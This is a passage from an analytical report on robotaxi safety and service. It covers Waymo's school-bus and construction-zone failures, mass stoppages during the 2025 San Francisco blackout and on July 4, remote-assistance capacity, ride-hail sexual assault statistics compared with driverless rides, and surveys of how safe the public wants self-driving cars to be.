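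Waymo has said it is confident that its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman says available data suggest the cars are perhaps ten times worse. Checking either claim properly requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars and the human drivers encountered.

The repeated violations can also be read as a failure in how Waymo approves and corrects its software. The August release made the cars worse at obeying a basic traffic law, and Waymo's checks before launch did not prevent it. Waymo finished installing a fix eight weeks after the first known event, and cars still passed buses afterward. In the construction case, Waymo's first precautions in Phoenix did not prevent the incidents in the Bay Area a month later.

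Several of these failures also began with a feature meant to make the car safer or less disruptive. Uber delayed braking to avoid false alarms, Cruise's car pulled over to get out of traffic, and Waymo's cars moved to avoid blocking buses. Testing each feature on its own could easily miss cases where it conflicts with a more important rule. Developers therefore need to test those conflicts directly, and to repeat the tests when they change seemingly unrelated parts of the software.

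The second reading deserves more weight in decisions about expansion. A low crash rate is a strong reason to let the existing cars keep running, but a company that wants 20,000 cars also has to show that it can catch shared faults before they spread across the fleet and that its fixes work. Regulators can limit service without stopping it, for example by keeping cars away from school buses at pickup time, or off freeways, until the company shows that it has solved the problem.

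NHTSA's planned standards for automated driving are partly a response to the problems with school buses, construction zones and emergency scenes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

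## Feasibility, reliability and quality of service

Crash records and defect investigations mostly cover cars that hit something or broke a traffic law. A robotaxi can also fail by stopping in front of an ambulance, or by staying in the depot whenever it snows. These failures don't raise the crash rate, and software that stops the car in uncertain situations may lower it. Regulators also need to know where and when a service runs, how often its cars get stuck, and how well it serves riders.

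### Where and when the cars can run

In August 2026, California's utilities commission approved the passenger safety plan that Waymo needed for its expansion (CPUC, 2026). Hubbard reports that the approval covers 18 counties, and that Waymo's filings now list 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796. These are the tracts where Waymo may carry passengers. Waymo said it would expand gradually, and the public data omit the number of trips in each tract, so the list doesn't show which tracts it already serves.

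Freeway access has been much less stable. A pause over construction zones began in May, and California imposed a ban in November. Hubbard estimates that Waymo's California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose to about 357,000 in September. The average ride also grew from 3.93 miles to 4.25, although airport trips and the larger service area may explain part of that. Losing freeways matters most on long trips, since ten miles takes 10 minutes at 60 mph and 24 minutes at 25 mph.

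Each airport grants its own permission. In a January filing, Waymo (2026) listed five California airports where it could carry passengers: San Francisco, San Jose, Palo Alto, San Carlos and Santa Monica. Since the November ban, its driverless cars have had to use surface streets to reach these airports.

Outsiders can't easily see a service's weather limits, because the company running it sets them and can change them at any time. Waymo changed its limits after some of its cars drove into standing water. Most of Waymo's miles come from places with little snow. A service that shuts down whenever it snows will have no crashes in snow, so a claim that its cars can handle snow should include how many hours they have driven in it. Shutting down may well be the safe choice, but it leaves riders to find another way home when the roads are at their worst.

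### Measuring how often cars get stuck

Until recently, California's reports on driverless passenger service covered collisions, traffic citations and complaints, but gave no detail about cars that stopped when they should have been moving, according to a decision by CPUC. The commission then added a duty to report these "stoppage events". It is one of several measures of reliability, each with a different weakness:

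| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppage event | A stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help | It can include ordinary waits in traffic |
| Retrieval | A car that a person has to come and move | It misses long blockages that end when the car drives on |
| Remote assistance stop | A stop in which remote staff help the car | Many are brief and harmless |
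| Blocked emergency response | A car in the way of a fire engine, ambulance or police | It depends on busy crews writing it down |
| Disengagement | A safety driver taking over, or the software handing back control, during testing | It depends on the test route and the driver |

Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Hubbard's figure of four stops per 100 rides overstates how often passengers experience a stop, because many stops happen when the car is empty. If stops are spread evenly over all miles, a rider on an average trip of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of one.

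The number of help requests per mile did not change between the second and third quarters. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need help nearly 100,000 times a week.

Nobody outside Waymo and the commission can calculate a similar rate for stoppage events, because the company claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures. San Francisco's transport agency wants the number, length and location of the stops made public. The case for disclosure is strong, since the stops happen on public streets and the city has to plan around them.

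Disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the software, are a better-known measure but a more misleading one. If one company tests on quiet suburban streets and its drivers take over once in 10,000 miles, while a rival tests downtown and its drivers take over once in 1,000, the rival may still have the better software. A company can also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before they step in, which makes testing more dangerous. An inattentive driver, like Uber's in Tempe, records no disengagement while a dangerous situation develops. The measure no longer applies once cars run without a safety driver.

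### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to company figures in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But in uncertain cases, a car would send remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and wait for an answer.

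Waymo's filing and a reply from the city, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals, without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
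| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for remote help rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages, nearly two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently counting each stoppage as a separate car. Waymo notes that some of the stoppages had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

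In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. The 96% figure doesn't reflect how long the cars were stopped, because a car that moved after three minutes and one that moved after 50 both count as resolved. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

City staff found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a transit vehicle, and one of those transit vehicles was 41 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency believes these counts are too low because crews had more urgent work than filing reports. It also concedes that its records can't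 cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

The hotline had failed before. During an emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers called it five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. This earlier failure makes it harder to treat what happened in December as an isolated event.

### Why so many cars need help at once

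When a traffic light is out, human drivers each decide for themselves when to go, often badly. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that leads one car to request help is likely to lead many others to do the same, and all the requests go to the same group of people.

That group can be small on an ordinary day. The California total is about 73 stops an hour, so if each stop took one person two minutes, two or three people could handle the average load. The group would need more people for busy hours and for any requests that cars send without stopping.

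Suppose a company has 20 remote staff on duty and each request from a car takes one minute, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If a blackout raises that to 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Even if requests then fell back to 10 a minute, the staff would need another half hour to clear the queue.

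The queue can also make itself longer, because each waiting car may block others, which then need help too. Some robotaxis that night were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is a fair criticism of how slowly Waymo suspended rides. But its engineers had also chosen to make the cars wait for confirmation, which is why a staffing problem led to blocked streets.

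Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Reducing requests this way is a better remedy than hiring alone, because no affordable number of staff could respond to every car in a large fleet at once. At the March hearing, the company said it had also given hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency.

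### July 4 and other mass stoppages

The blackout remedy did little to help in the next big failure, which had different causes. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the traffic afterward, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby lost cell service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help, and that Waymo has too few remote staff to free 100 cars at once even with a working connection.

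Some of the cars sat in traffic until their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo has confirmed this but has not said how many cars were involved. Remote advice can't move a car with a flat battery, so the company needs to get cars out of the area before a jam forms, or keep more charge in reserve on such nights.

It is unclear how much of the jam Waymo caused. Uber told city supervisors that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 p.m., and blamed Waymo for blocking key roads. But Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure measures only how slow traffic was. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a line of stalled Waymos blocked a connecting road, but that unexpectedly large crowds had also arrived, many by car. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors,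 called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things", though he still wants state regulators to consider banning Waymo from the streets during major events.

In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said that such a ban could work briefly but not permanently, because people such as emergency room staff still have to get to work. His objection will become stronger as more people depend on the cars. For now, keeping robotaxis out of a few crowded streets for one evening would inconvenience riders only slightly.

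Mass stoppages are harder to study in China, where, according to Shladover, censors remove posts about driverless cars. This affects reports of breakdowns as well as crashes, so foreigners can't tell how often stoppages happen from the few they hear about.

### Firefighters, ambulances and the federal demand

When a driverless car blocks San Francisco firefighters, they first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it manually. All of this takes a firefighter away from the emergency. After July 4, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that, according to reports, the manual override "did not work as designed".

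On July 8, NHTSA (2026) told the developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to signs of danger such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA did not name companies or specific incidents in the letter, according to Carrier Management (2026), so outsiders can't use it to calculate a rate or tell which fleets were responsible. Local media had reported one possible example in late May, when a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to an apartment fire.

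NHTSA called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", the kind of gap in capability that ISO 21448 covers. By using that term, the agency treated the failures as a weakness that developers must fix rather than bad luck in rare circumstances. Zoox's recall that month was over heavy smoke, one of the dangers on the agency's list.

The agency planned to meet developers by the end of July to discuss solutions. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg, in an interview republished by Claims Journal, that emergency crews don't bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off". Lurie asked California for proof that the systems can handle large incidents, and for more openness before, during and after big events. In late July he also backed Representative Kevin Mullin's bill in Congress (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).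 California approved Waymo's expansion a few weeks later.

Crash statistics would not include the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in December. Human drivers also block ambulances, and nobody counted how many did so that night. But most human drivers can respond to a shout or siren without waiting for a call center, so a city can reasonably ask a company to show how quickly it can clear its cars from a street.

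### The people who answer

Remote staff advise the car but don't drive it, so they can do little in some emergencies, but the car can keep driving if it loses its connection to them. If it then meets something it can't resolve, it has to stop and wait. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis stuck in place after an earthquake, flood or fire, any of which could also bring down cell networks.

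Waymo refused to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many cars it has for each remote worker. Koopman puts the staff at "a few dozen". If that means 40 people on duty for a fleet of 4,000, each would support about 100 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help, so a more useful test would be how long they wait for an answer in the busiest hour of the year, and how often the answer is wrong.

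Where agents are based may also matter. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan. Someone far away may not know local roads or laws, but a power cut or earthquake in San Francisco won't affect staff in another state.

Senator Ed Markey questioned several companies and found that their policies and the qualifications they require "vary widely". He urged NHTSA to investigate (Markey, 2026). Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, said the December failure showed a need to regulate how operators use remote help, according to Insurance Journal.

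### Compared with a human ride-hail driver

Most riders would otherwise take an Uber, a Lyft or a taxi, so those are the natural comparison for quality of service. Some of the best public figures for Waymo come from its own reports to the state. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million ride requests in California in the last quarter of 2025. That share stayed between 95% and 96% all year, even though requests rose by 40% in the final quarter.

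Still, about 175,000 requests that quarter did not lead to a ride. The headline figure doesn't separate riders who changed their minds from riders whose car never came. It may also leave out people who saw a long wait in the app and never made a request. Comparing it with the cancellation rate of a service with human drivers would be misleading unless both companies counted requests the same way.

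Riders made 13 complaints per 100,000 trips in the same quarter, or about one every 7,700 trips. People complain more readily if the app makes it easy, so this figure is better for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies. Complaints can evidently rise even as a service becomes safer. Hubbard reports that they rose in the third quarter of 2026, while the collisions Waymo reported to the state fell from 291 to 201.

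Waiting times and fares change from minute to minute, so company averages are a poor guide to which service is quicker or cheaper. For a fair test, researchers would request the same trip from Waymo, Uber and Lyft at the same moment, at different hours and in different neighborhoods. They would record the wait, the walk to the car, the arrival time and the full price, including any tip to a human driver. A robotaxi that doesn't use freeways could compare poorly on long trips even if it does better on short ones.

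California requires companies to report pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb. This is a sensible measure of accuracy, because a rider who gets out in a traffic lane may step in front of a cyclist. But human drivers double-park too, and the reports can't show whether driverless cars do worse until someone measures both in the same way.

How well driverless cars serve disabled riders depends on the disability. A driverless car can't refuse a passenger with a guide dog, as human drivers sometimes do, but it also can't fold a wheelchair or help a blind passenger find the door when it has stopped halfway down the block. An average across all riders could hide these differences, so companies should report completed trips and waiting times separately for riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle.

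Comfort is even harder to compare. Some riders like having no driver to talk to, while others would want one if the car got stuck. Waymo's support staff contact passengers in a stopped car. The company tells passengers to stay buckled in, but they may get out. Star ratings aren't a reliable way to compare comfort, because people who distrust driverless cars rarely ride in them, and passengers may give a human driver five stars out of kindness.

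## Assault and harassment in rides with and without a driver

Some people prefer a driverless taxi because they don't want to be alone in a car with a stranger. Removing the driver rules out an assault by the driver, but another passenger or someone on the street can still attack a rider, and no driver is there to drive away or witness the attack. No robotaxi operator publishes a count of assaults comparable to Uber's or Lyft's, so this section starts with evidence from cars that have drivers.

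### What Uber and Lyft report

Uber and Lyft both sort complaints into 21 categories drawn up by RALIANCE, a partnership that works to end sexual violence. Their safety reports count only the five most serious: penetration without consent, attempted penetration, touching a sexual body part, kissing a sexual body part, and kissing a non-sexual body part. The counts below come from Uber's *2021-2022 US Safety Report* and Lyft (2026). Trip totals for the earlier Uber periods come from The Washington Times (2022), and those for Lyft come from Axios' *Lyft safety report shows more fatalities, fewer serious sexual assaults* (2024).

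| Company and period | Trips | Reports in the five categories | Reports per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017–18 | 2.3 billion | 5,981 | 2.6 |
| Uber, 2019–20 | 2.1 billion | 3,824 | 1.8 |
| Uber, 2021–22 | 1.87 billion | 2,717 | 1.5 |
| Lyft, 2017–19 | 1.75 billion | 4,158 | 2.4 |
| Lyft, 2020–22 | 1.41 billion | 2,651 | 1.9 |

These are still the newest figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found in *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026) that neither company had published counts for 2023 through 2025. Uber told GAO that its next report would appear by the end of 2026.

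Uber says its rate fell by 44% between the first period and the last, which matches the table. Its report also gives a 38% fall between the first two periods, but the fall calculated from the counts and trips is about 30%.

In 2021–22, drivers were the accused in 68% of Uber's reports, riders in 31% and someone else in about 1%. The drivers' share was higher for the most serious acts. It was 90% for reports of penetration and 48% for reports of kissing a non-sexual body part.

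Per trip, reports against riders fell by about 60% and reports against drivers by about 30%. Because riders made up 45% of the accused in 2017–18, most of Uber's improvement came from the fall in reports against riders. Assault by drivers, which a driverless car rules out, has therefore fallen by less than Uber's headline figure.

### How the count depends on the definition

In May 2026 Lyft became the first ride-hail company to publish every category. Its figures for 2022, when it provided about 538 million rides, show how much the definition matters:

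| What counts | Reports in 2022 | Rides per report |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration without consent | 135 | 4 million |
| The five most serious categories | 1,038 | 520,000 |
| All ten categories of sexual assault | 5,257 | 100,000 |
| All sexual assault and misconduct | 47,000 | 11,400 |

The last row includes 12,486 reports of flirting and 2,116 of staring or leering. It also includes 2,179 reports of masturbation or indecent exposure. Most passengers would consider these serious, but the five-category count leaves them out.

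San Francisco Public Press reported in 2022 that California's utilities commission had let Uber and Lyft define assault differently in their mandatory filings since at least 2017 (*Utilities Agency Admits More Problems in Tracking Ride-Hailing Assaults*). The commission voted in August 2025 to release safety data on both companies but hadn't done so by the following June, according to Rosenfeld (2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn’t*). A San Francisco transportation leader was still asking for the data in October (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

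Police records miss many sexual assaults in ride-hail cars. In Chicago, GAO found 10 that police had linked to ride-hail services from 2023 through 2025, during about 268 million ride-hail trips. That is one per 27 million trips, about a fortieth of the rate that Uber and Lyft together reported nationally for 2021–22. Many victims never go to the police, and Chicago's officers don't have to record that a crime involved a ride-hail car. Police linked no sexual assaults to taxis, but taxis made only 20 million trips, so fewer than one would be expected even at the ride-hail rate.

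### The court records and Uber's reply

*Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), an August 2025 New York Times investigation, found in sealed court records that 400,181 Uber trips in the United States had led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct from 2017 through 2022, or about one trip in 15,700. Uber had disclosed 12,522 serious assaults for the same six years.

Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied the same day in *Uber’s record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025). She argued that the vast majority of the reports were less serious and non-physical, such as comments about appearance. Uber had not audited most of them, and some came from people who wanted a refund. In total, the reports amounted to 0.006% of 6.3 billion trips.

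As the reply says, 400,181 is not a count of sexual assaults. But Nilles told Steel that about 75% of the reports were "less serious", and the remaining 100,000 or so are eight times the number Uber had published. Many of those probably fall between the "less serious" reports and the published categories, as indecent exposure does. Nilles also gives a rate of 1 in 5 million trips for "the most serious reports", but this covers only penetration. The rate for all five published categories is about ten times as high.

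The true number of incidents is higher than the reported number because some people don't report. Uber employees acknowledged that people may stay silent out of shame, or out of fear because many drivers learn where their passengers live. A change in the rate of reports can therefore reflect people's willingness to report as well as a change in behavior.

Passengers have filed more than 3,000 lawsuits against Uber over assault or harassment by drivers. By October 2026, plaintiffs had won the last two federal trials, and Uber had settled the next test case before it began, according to *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) by Consumer Notice, a site that refers people to lawyers. The trials are mainly about whether Uber is responsible for what its drivers do. They can change the company's incentives, but they can't show how often assaults happen. In June 2026,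 Uber adopted stricter background checks for its American drivers (Moon, *Uber expands US driver background checks after sexual assault lawsuits*, 2026).

### Assaults on drivers

Drivers are also victims of assault. Of the 36 people who died in physical assaults connected with Uber trips in 2021–22, 61% were drivers and 39% were riders. Nearly a third of the drivers' deaths involved vehicle theft.

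The best figures on nonfatal assaults in GAO's review come from Los Angeles. From 2021 through 2023, police there recorded ride-hail drivers as victims of 249 physical assaults and as suspects in 95. They recorded drivers as victims of 11 sexual assaults and as suspects in 40. Some of these cases were fights with other motorists rather than passengers.

A driverless car prevents attacks on drivers as well as attacks by them. A study that counted only harm to passengers would miss the protection of drivers, which may be the larger benefit for physical violence. Some workers could still be attacked, because companies send people out to retrieve stranded cars.

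### Riders trapped by people outside

The best-documented danger to passengers in driverless cars comes from people outside the car. In 2024 two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo in San Francisco and demanded her phone number while the car waited for them to move (KQED). Green said she had felt like "a sitting duck" but concluded that Waymo was still safer than ride-hailing, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). Four passengers, three of them women, told The Washington Post that people had followed their cars, blocked them or tried to get in (*Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted*, 2024). One called 911 while being followed, and the dispatcher said police couldn't send a car to a moving vehicle.

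Two attacks in San Francisco in 2026 were more violent. In January a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two others for about six minutes, shouting at them for "giving money to a robot" (SFist, *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked*, 2026). Waymo's support staff stayed on the phone and told them to remain inside. The car drove off only after cheering bystanders had distracted the man and he moved away from it, according to a New York Times account reposted by globalcommunityweekly as *Trapped Inside a Self Driving Car*. A police report supported Fulop's story. Waymo called the incident a "rare occurrence".

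On May 9 two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson and smashed its windows. One of them had grabbed the bumper, and remote staff declined Watson's request to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. Watson was stuck in the front passenger seat for about 10 minutes and thought he would be killed. He later sought therapy.

Other attacks target the vehicle itself. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed a Waymo's windows and set it on fire with fireworks (Fortune, 2024). In Denver, a man trapped Waymos behind traffic cones and threw eggs at them more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). His car was registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hail service.

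Human drivers also meet aggressive people, but these attackers had reasons specific to driverless cars. Fulop's attacker hated robots, and anyone can hold a Waymo in place by standing in front of it. Nobody can say how much more often this happens to driverless cars, because Uber and Lyft don't publish figures on non-fatal physical assaults.

### Dangers inside the car

A robotaxi can carry two people who know each other, and one may assault the other. According to Uber's report, most people who commit sexual violence are known to the victim. A human driver might intervene, or deter the attacker by being there. A cabin camera may also deter some people, but it can't intervene.

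A stranger could also slip into the car when it unlocks for a pickup, or stay hidden after an earlier ride. A human driver should notice either one. An abusive partner who shares a rider's login might be able to follow the rider's trips, as with any ride-hail app. No public figures show how common any of these events are in driverless cars, but that doesn't mean they don't occur.

### How many driverless trips would show a difference

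Sexual assault is much easier to measure than road deaths in one respect, because a fleet needs far fewer trips. Under the zero-event rule, the fleet must complete about three times as many trips as human-driven cars average per report, with no reports of its own. If driverless cars are truly twice as safe, the test that allows for some reports needs as many trips as would produce about 19 reports in human-driven cars.

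| Outcome, at Uber's 2021–22 rate | Trips per report | Trips needed with no reports | Trips needed if twice as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five most serious categories | 690,000 | 2.1 million | 13 million |
| Penetration without consent | 5.3 million | 16 million | 100 million |
| Fatal physical assault | 52 million | 156 million | 1 billion |

Waymo's mileage gives a rough estimate of its passenger trips. If about 55% of its 271.3 million miles through June 2026 had a rider aboard, and rides averaged 4 miles, as they do in California, it had made about 37 million passenger trips by then. At half a million more a week, the total by early December would be between 40 and 50 million.

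Waymo has almost certainly provided enough rides to compare its rate of serious sexual assault with Uber's. At Uber's rate, 45 million trips would produce about 65 reports in the five categories, including 8 or 9 of penetration. They would produce fewer than one killing, so comparing fatal assaults will require many more trips.

The comparison lacks a count of assaults and harassment in driverless rides. To provide one, Waymo would have to sort its riders' complaints into the same categories Uber uses and publish them with its number of trips. Differences between the two services would still affect the comparison. Uber's average trip is about 9.4 miles, more than twice as long as Waymo's, so its passengers spend longer in the car. Uber also counts assaults within 48 hours after a trip if the app had paired the two people, but a driverless ride has no driver to pair with the rider. The time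 and place of trips matter too, because assaults on Uber rides typically happen late at night and on weekends, after pickups near bars.

The human rate may also have changed since 2022. Steel reports that serious sexual assaults rose from 2023 to 2024, while Uber expects its rate for 2023 onward to be below its 2017 rate. If the human rate had halved, Waymo would need 26 million trips instead of 13 million for the second test in the top row, and it has probably driven that many.

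Serious sexual assault is very likely rarer in driverless cars, although we have no count of cases there. Uber drivers are reported for about one such assault per million trips, so at that rate 45 million driverless trips have avoided roughly 45 reports. To cancel that benefit, fellow passengers and strangers would have to commit about 45 more such assaults than they would have in human-driven cars. None of the attacks on Green, Fulop or Watson would belong in the five categories. Journalists hear about only some cases, but there is a wide gap between the attacks they have reported and 45 additional serious assaults.

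The same can't be said of harassment in general or of physical attacks. Blocking a car to demand a phone number would probably count as misconduct under the wider definition, and there is no baseline for nonfatal attacks in rides with human drivers. Passengers may well have traded a small risk of assault by a driver for a greater risk of being trapped by a stranger, which is usually less harmful but sometimes terrifying.

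### Safeguards and their costs

Waymo's cars stop for people in their way, which protects pedestrians but also lets an attacker keep a car from leaving. The company told riders that it would not remotely order a car to leave while someone was standing nearby, according to Hoodline (2026). This caution is reasonable because an agent watching through cameras could misjudge where a person is, and a car that moves with someone underneath can drag them, as happened in the Cruise crash.

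A fixed rule against moving is too strict when someone is breaking the car's windows. The car could reverse or steer away if its sensors show a clear path, and a trained agent could approve the move. Letting the passenger take over would be riskier, because they may be drunk, panicked or unable to drive. Waymo could also give emergency dispatchers the car's live location, which would help when someone is following it.

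Emergency buttons work only if the passenger can use them. In December 2023 a woman in Houston told Uber that she had been intoxicated and woke up in a motel with her driver, who had raped her. Steel reports that Uber's system detected that the car had left its route and tried to contact her three times. She didn't answer, and a trip that should have taken 22 minutes stayed open for about five hours. A driverless car has no driver who could take a sleeping passenger to a motel, but someone still has to notice if she doesn't get out.

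Cabin cameras can let staff see incidents that a passenger can't report. In September 2026 Waymo called the police after noticing two riders handling an assault rifle (Landymore (2026), in *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*). But a company can also watch people who have done nothing wrong, and staff could misuse the footage. In Uber's system for drivers who film trips on their phones, neither the driver nor the company can view a recording unless someone reports an incident. This protects privacy better, but it means staff can't use the video to help while an incident is happening.

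Access to the footage also matters. According to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), Waymo refused to give Watson the video of the attack on him, saying he had no proper legal justification. Police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges over its damaged car. A passenger who was in the car during an attack should have more access to the evidence than this arrangement gives.

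Human-driven services could make some of the same gains. Uber found that the threat of recording deters misconduct even when the camera is off, but it decided not to require cameras. Internal messages show that a main reason was that it wanted to keep classifying drivers as contractors. Nilles also cites privacy and practical problems. GAO mentions a 2013 study of a related crime, the killing of taxi drivers, which found a threefold reduction in cities that required cameras in taxis compared with cities that didn't.

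Uber also found in its experiments that matching women drivers with women passengers made rides much safer for both. It held back the option in the United States, partly because it feared discrimination lawsuits that might cost more than $100 million, then in July 2025 announced a pilot in three cities. Uber and Lyft now both offer this option, but neither guarantees a match, and the wait may be long late at night, when the risk is greatest. A driverless car doesn't depend on which drivers are working, but riders can use one only where the service runs.

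## What the public asks for

A good crash record may not persuade people who refuse to get into a driverless car, or who don't want one on their street. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how safe the public thinks the cars need to be. Most people say they should be much safer than human drivers, but how much safer depends a good deal on the question asked.

### Experiments on acceptable risk

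Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China how acceptable they found each of a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, rather than asking them to name a safety level. About half judged the risks as part of ordinary traffic, and the rest as part of a future where cars drive themselves. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

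The more frequent a risk was, the fewer people accepted it. The researchers fitted a curve for each kind of car and compared the risks that the same share of people would accept. Half of the Koreans accepted 10 deaths a year per million people from human driving, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars. Averaged over a range of acceptance rates, Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones, and people in China wanted them to be 4.7 times as safe. For injuries, Koreans wanted them to be 4.0 times as safe and people in China 2.4 times.

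The ratios are more useful than the risks themselves. Koreans still use the roads even though South Korea's actual death rate was about 85 per million, more than eight times what half the participants would accept from human drivers.

In a follow-up experiment, 273 Korean students imagined a taxi that was exactly as safe as the average human driver. Their average willingness to ride was 6.1 out of 10 if a person drove it and 4.6 if it drove itself. Another 120 young Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, and their average was 5.6. The gap between that and the human driver's score could be due to chance, though they were still more afraid of the self-driving taxi.

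Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, used the polling company YouGov to ask 1,745 people in the United States how many of the average driver's crashes an Uber or Lyft would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the margin for early sales in RAND's model.

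In two further studies, participants said what share of American drivers a self-driving car would have to beat. In the larger one, 1,925 online workers required the car, on average, to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. These percentages can't be converted into crash reductions. The question in the smaller study, of 896 people, was also confusing because its examples described cuts in the risk of death while the answer scale ranked drivers.

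### Why people demand more of a machine

Most people think they drive better than average. In the first American survey, the median participant believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. This could be partly true, since a few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate. In the earlier example, where impaired drivers cover 5% of miles, about 31% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like the unimpaired majority. But in the second survey, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, and half the population can't be in the safest quarter.

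People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more of self-driving cars, but overconfidence may not be the cause. Shariff and colleagues told about half of the online workers they surveyed that people tend to overrate themselves. Those workers then ranked themselves 12 percentage points lower and accepted human drivers who were less safe, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't fall by a detectable amount.

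A second explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs as well as a person. It fits the higher demands people placed on self-driving cars in all three American studies. In the Chinese and Korean experiments, lower trust explained why people accepted less risk from a self-driving car, while fear did more to explain why they didn't want to ride in one.

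People may also judge a self-driving car's crash more harshly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people considered such a crash more severe than an equivalent one by a conventional car. They also cite a paper by Awad and colleagues that suggests the opposite, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. The two findings may be compatible, because a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame.

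Promises of safety could make the reaction worse. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded higher damages when a smoke alarm started a fire than when a refrigerator did. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may provoke a similar sense of betrayal when one kills someone, although the experiments didn't involve cars.

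### Polls from 2025 and 2026

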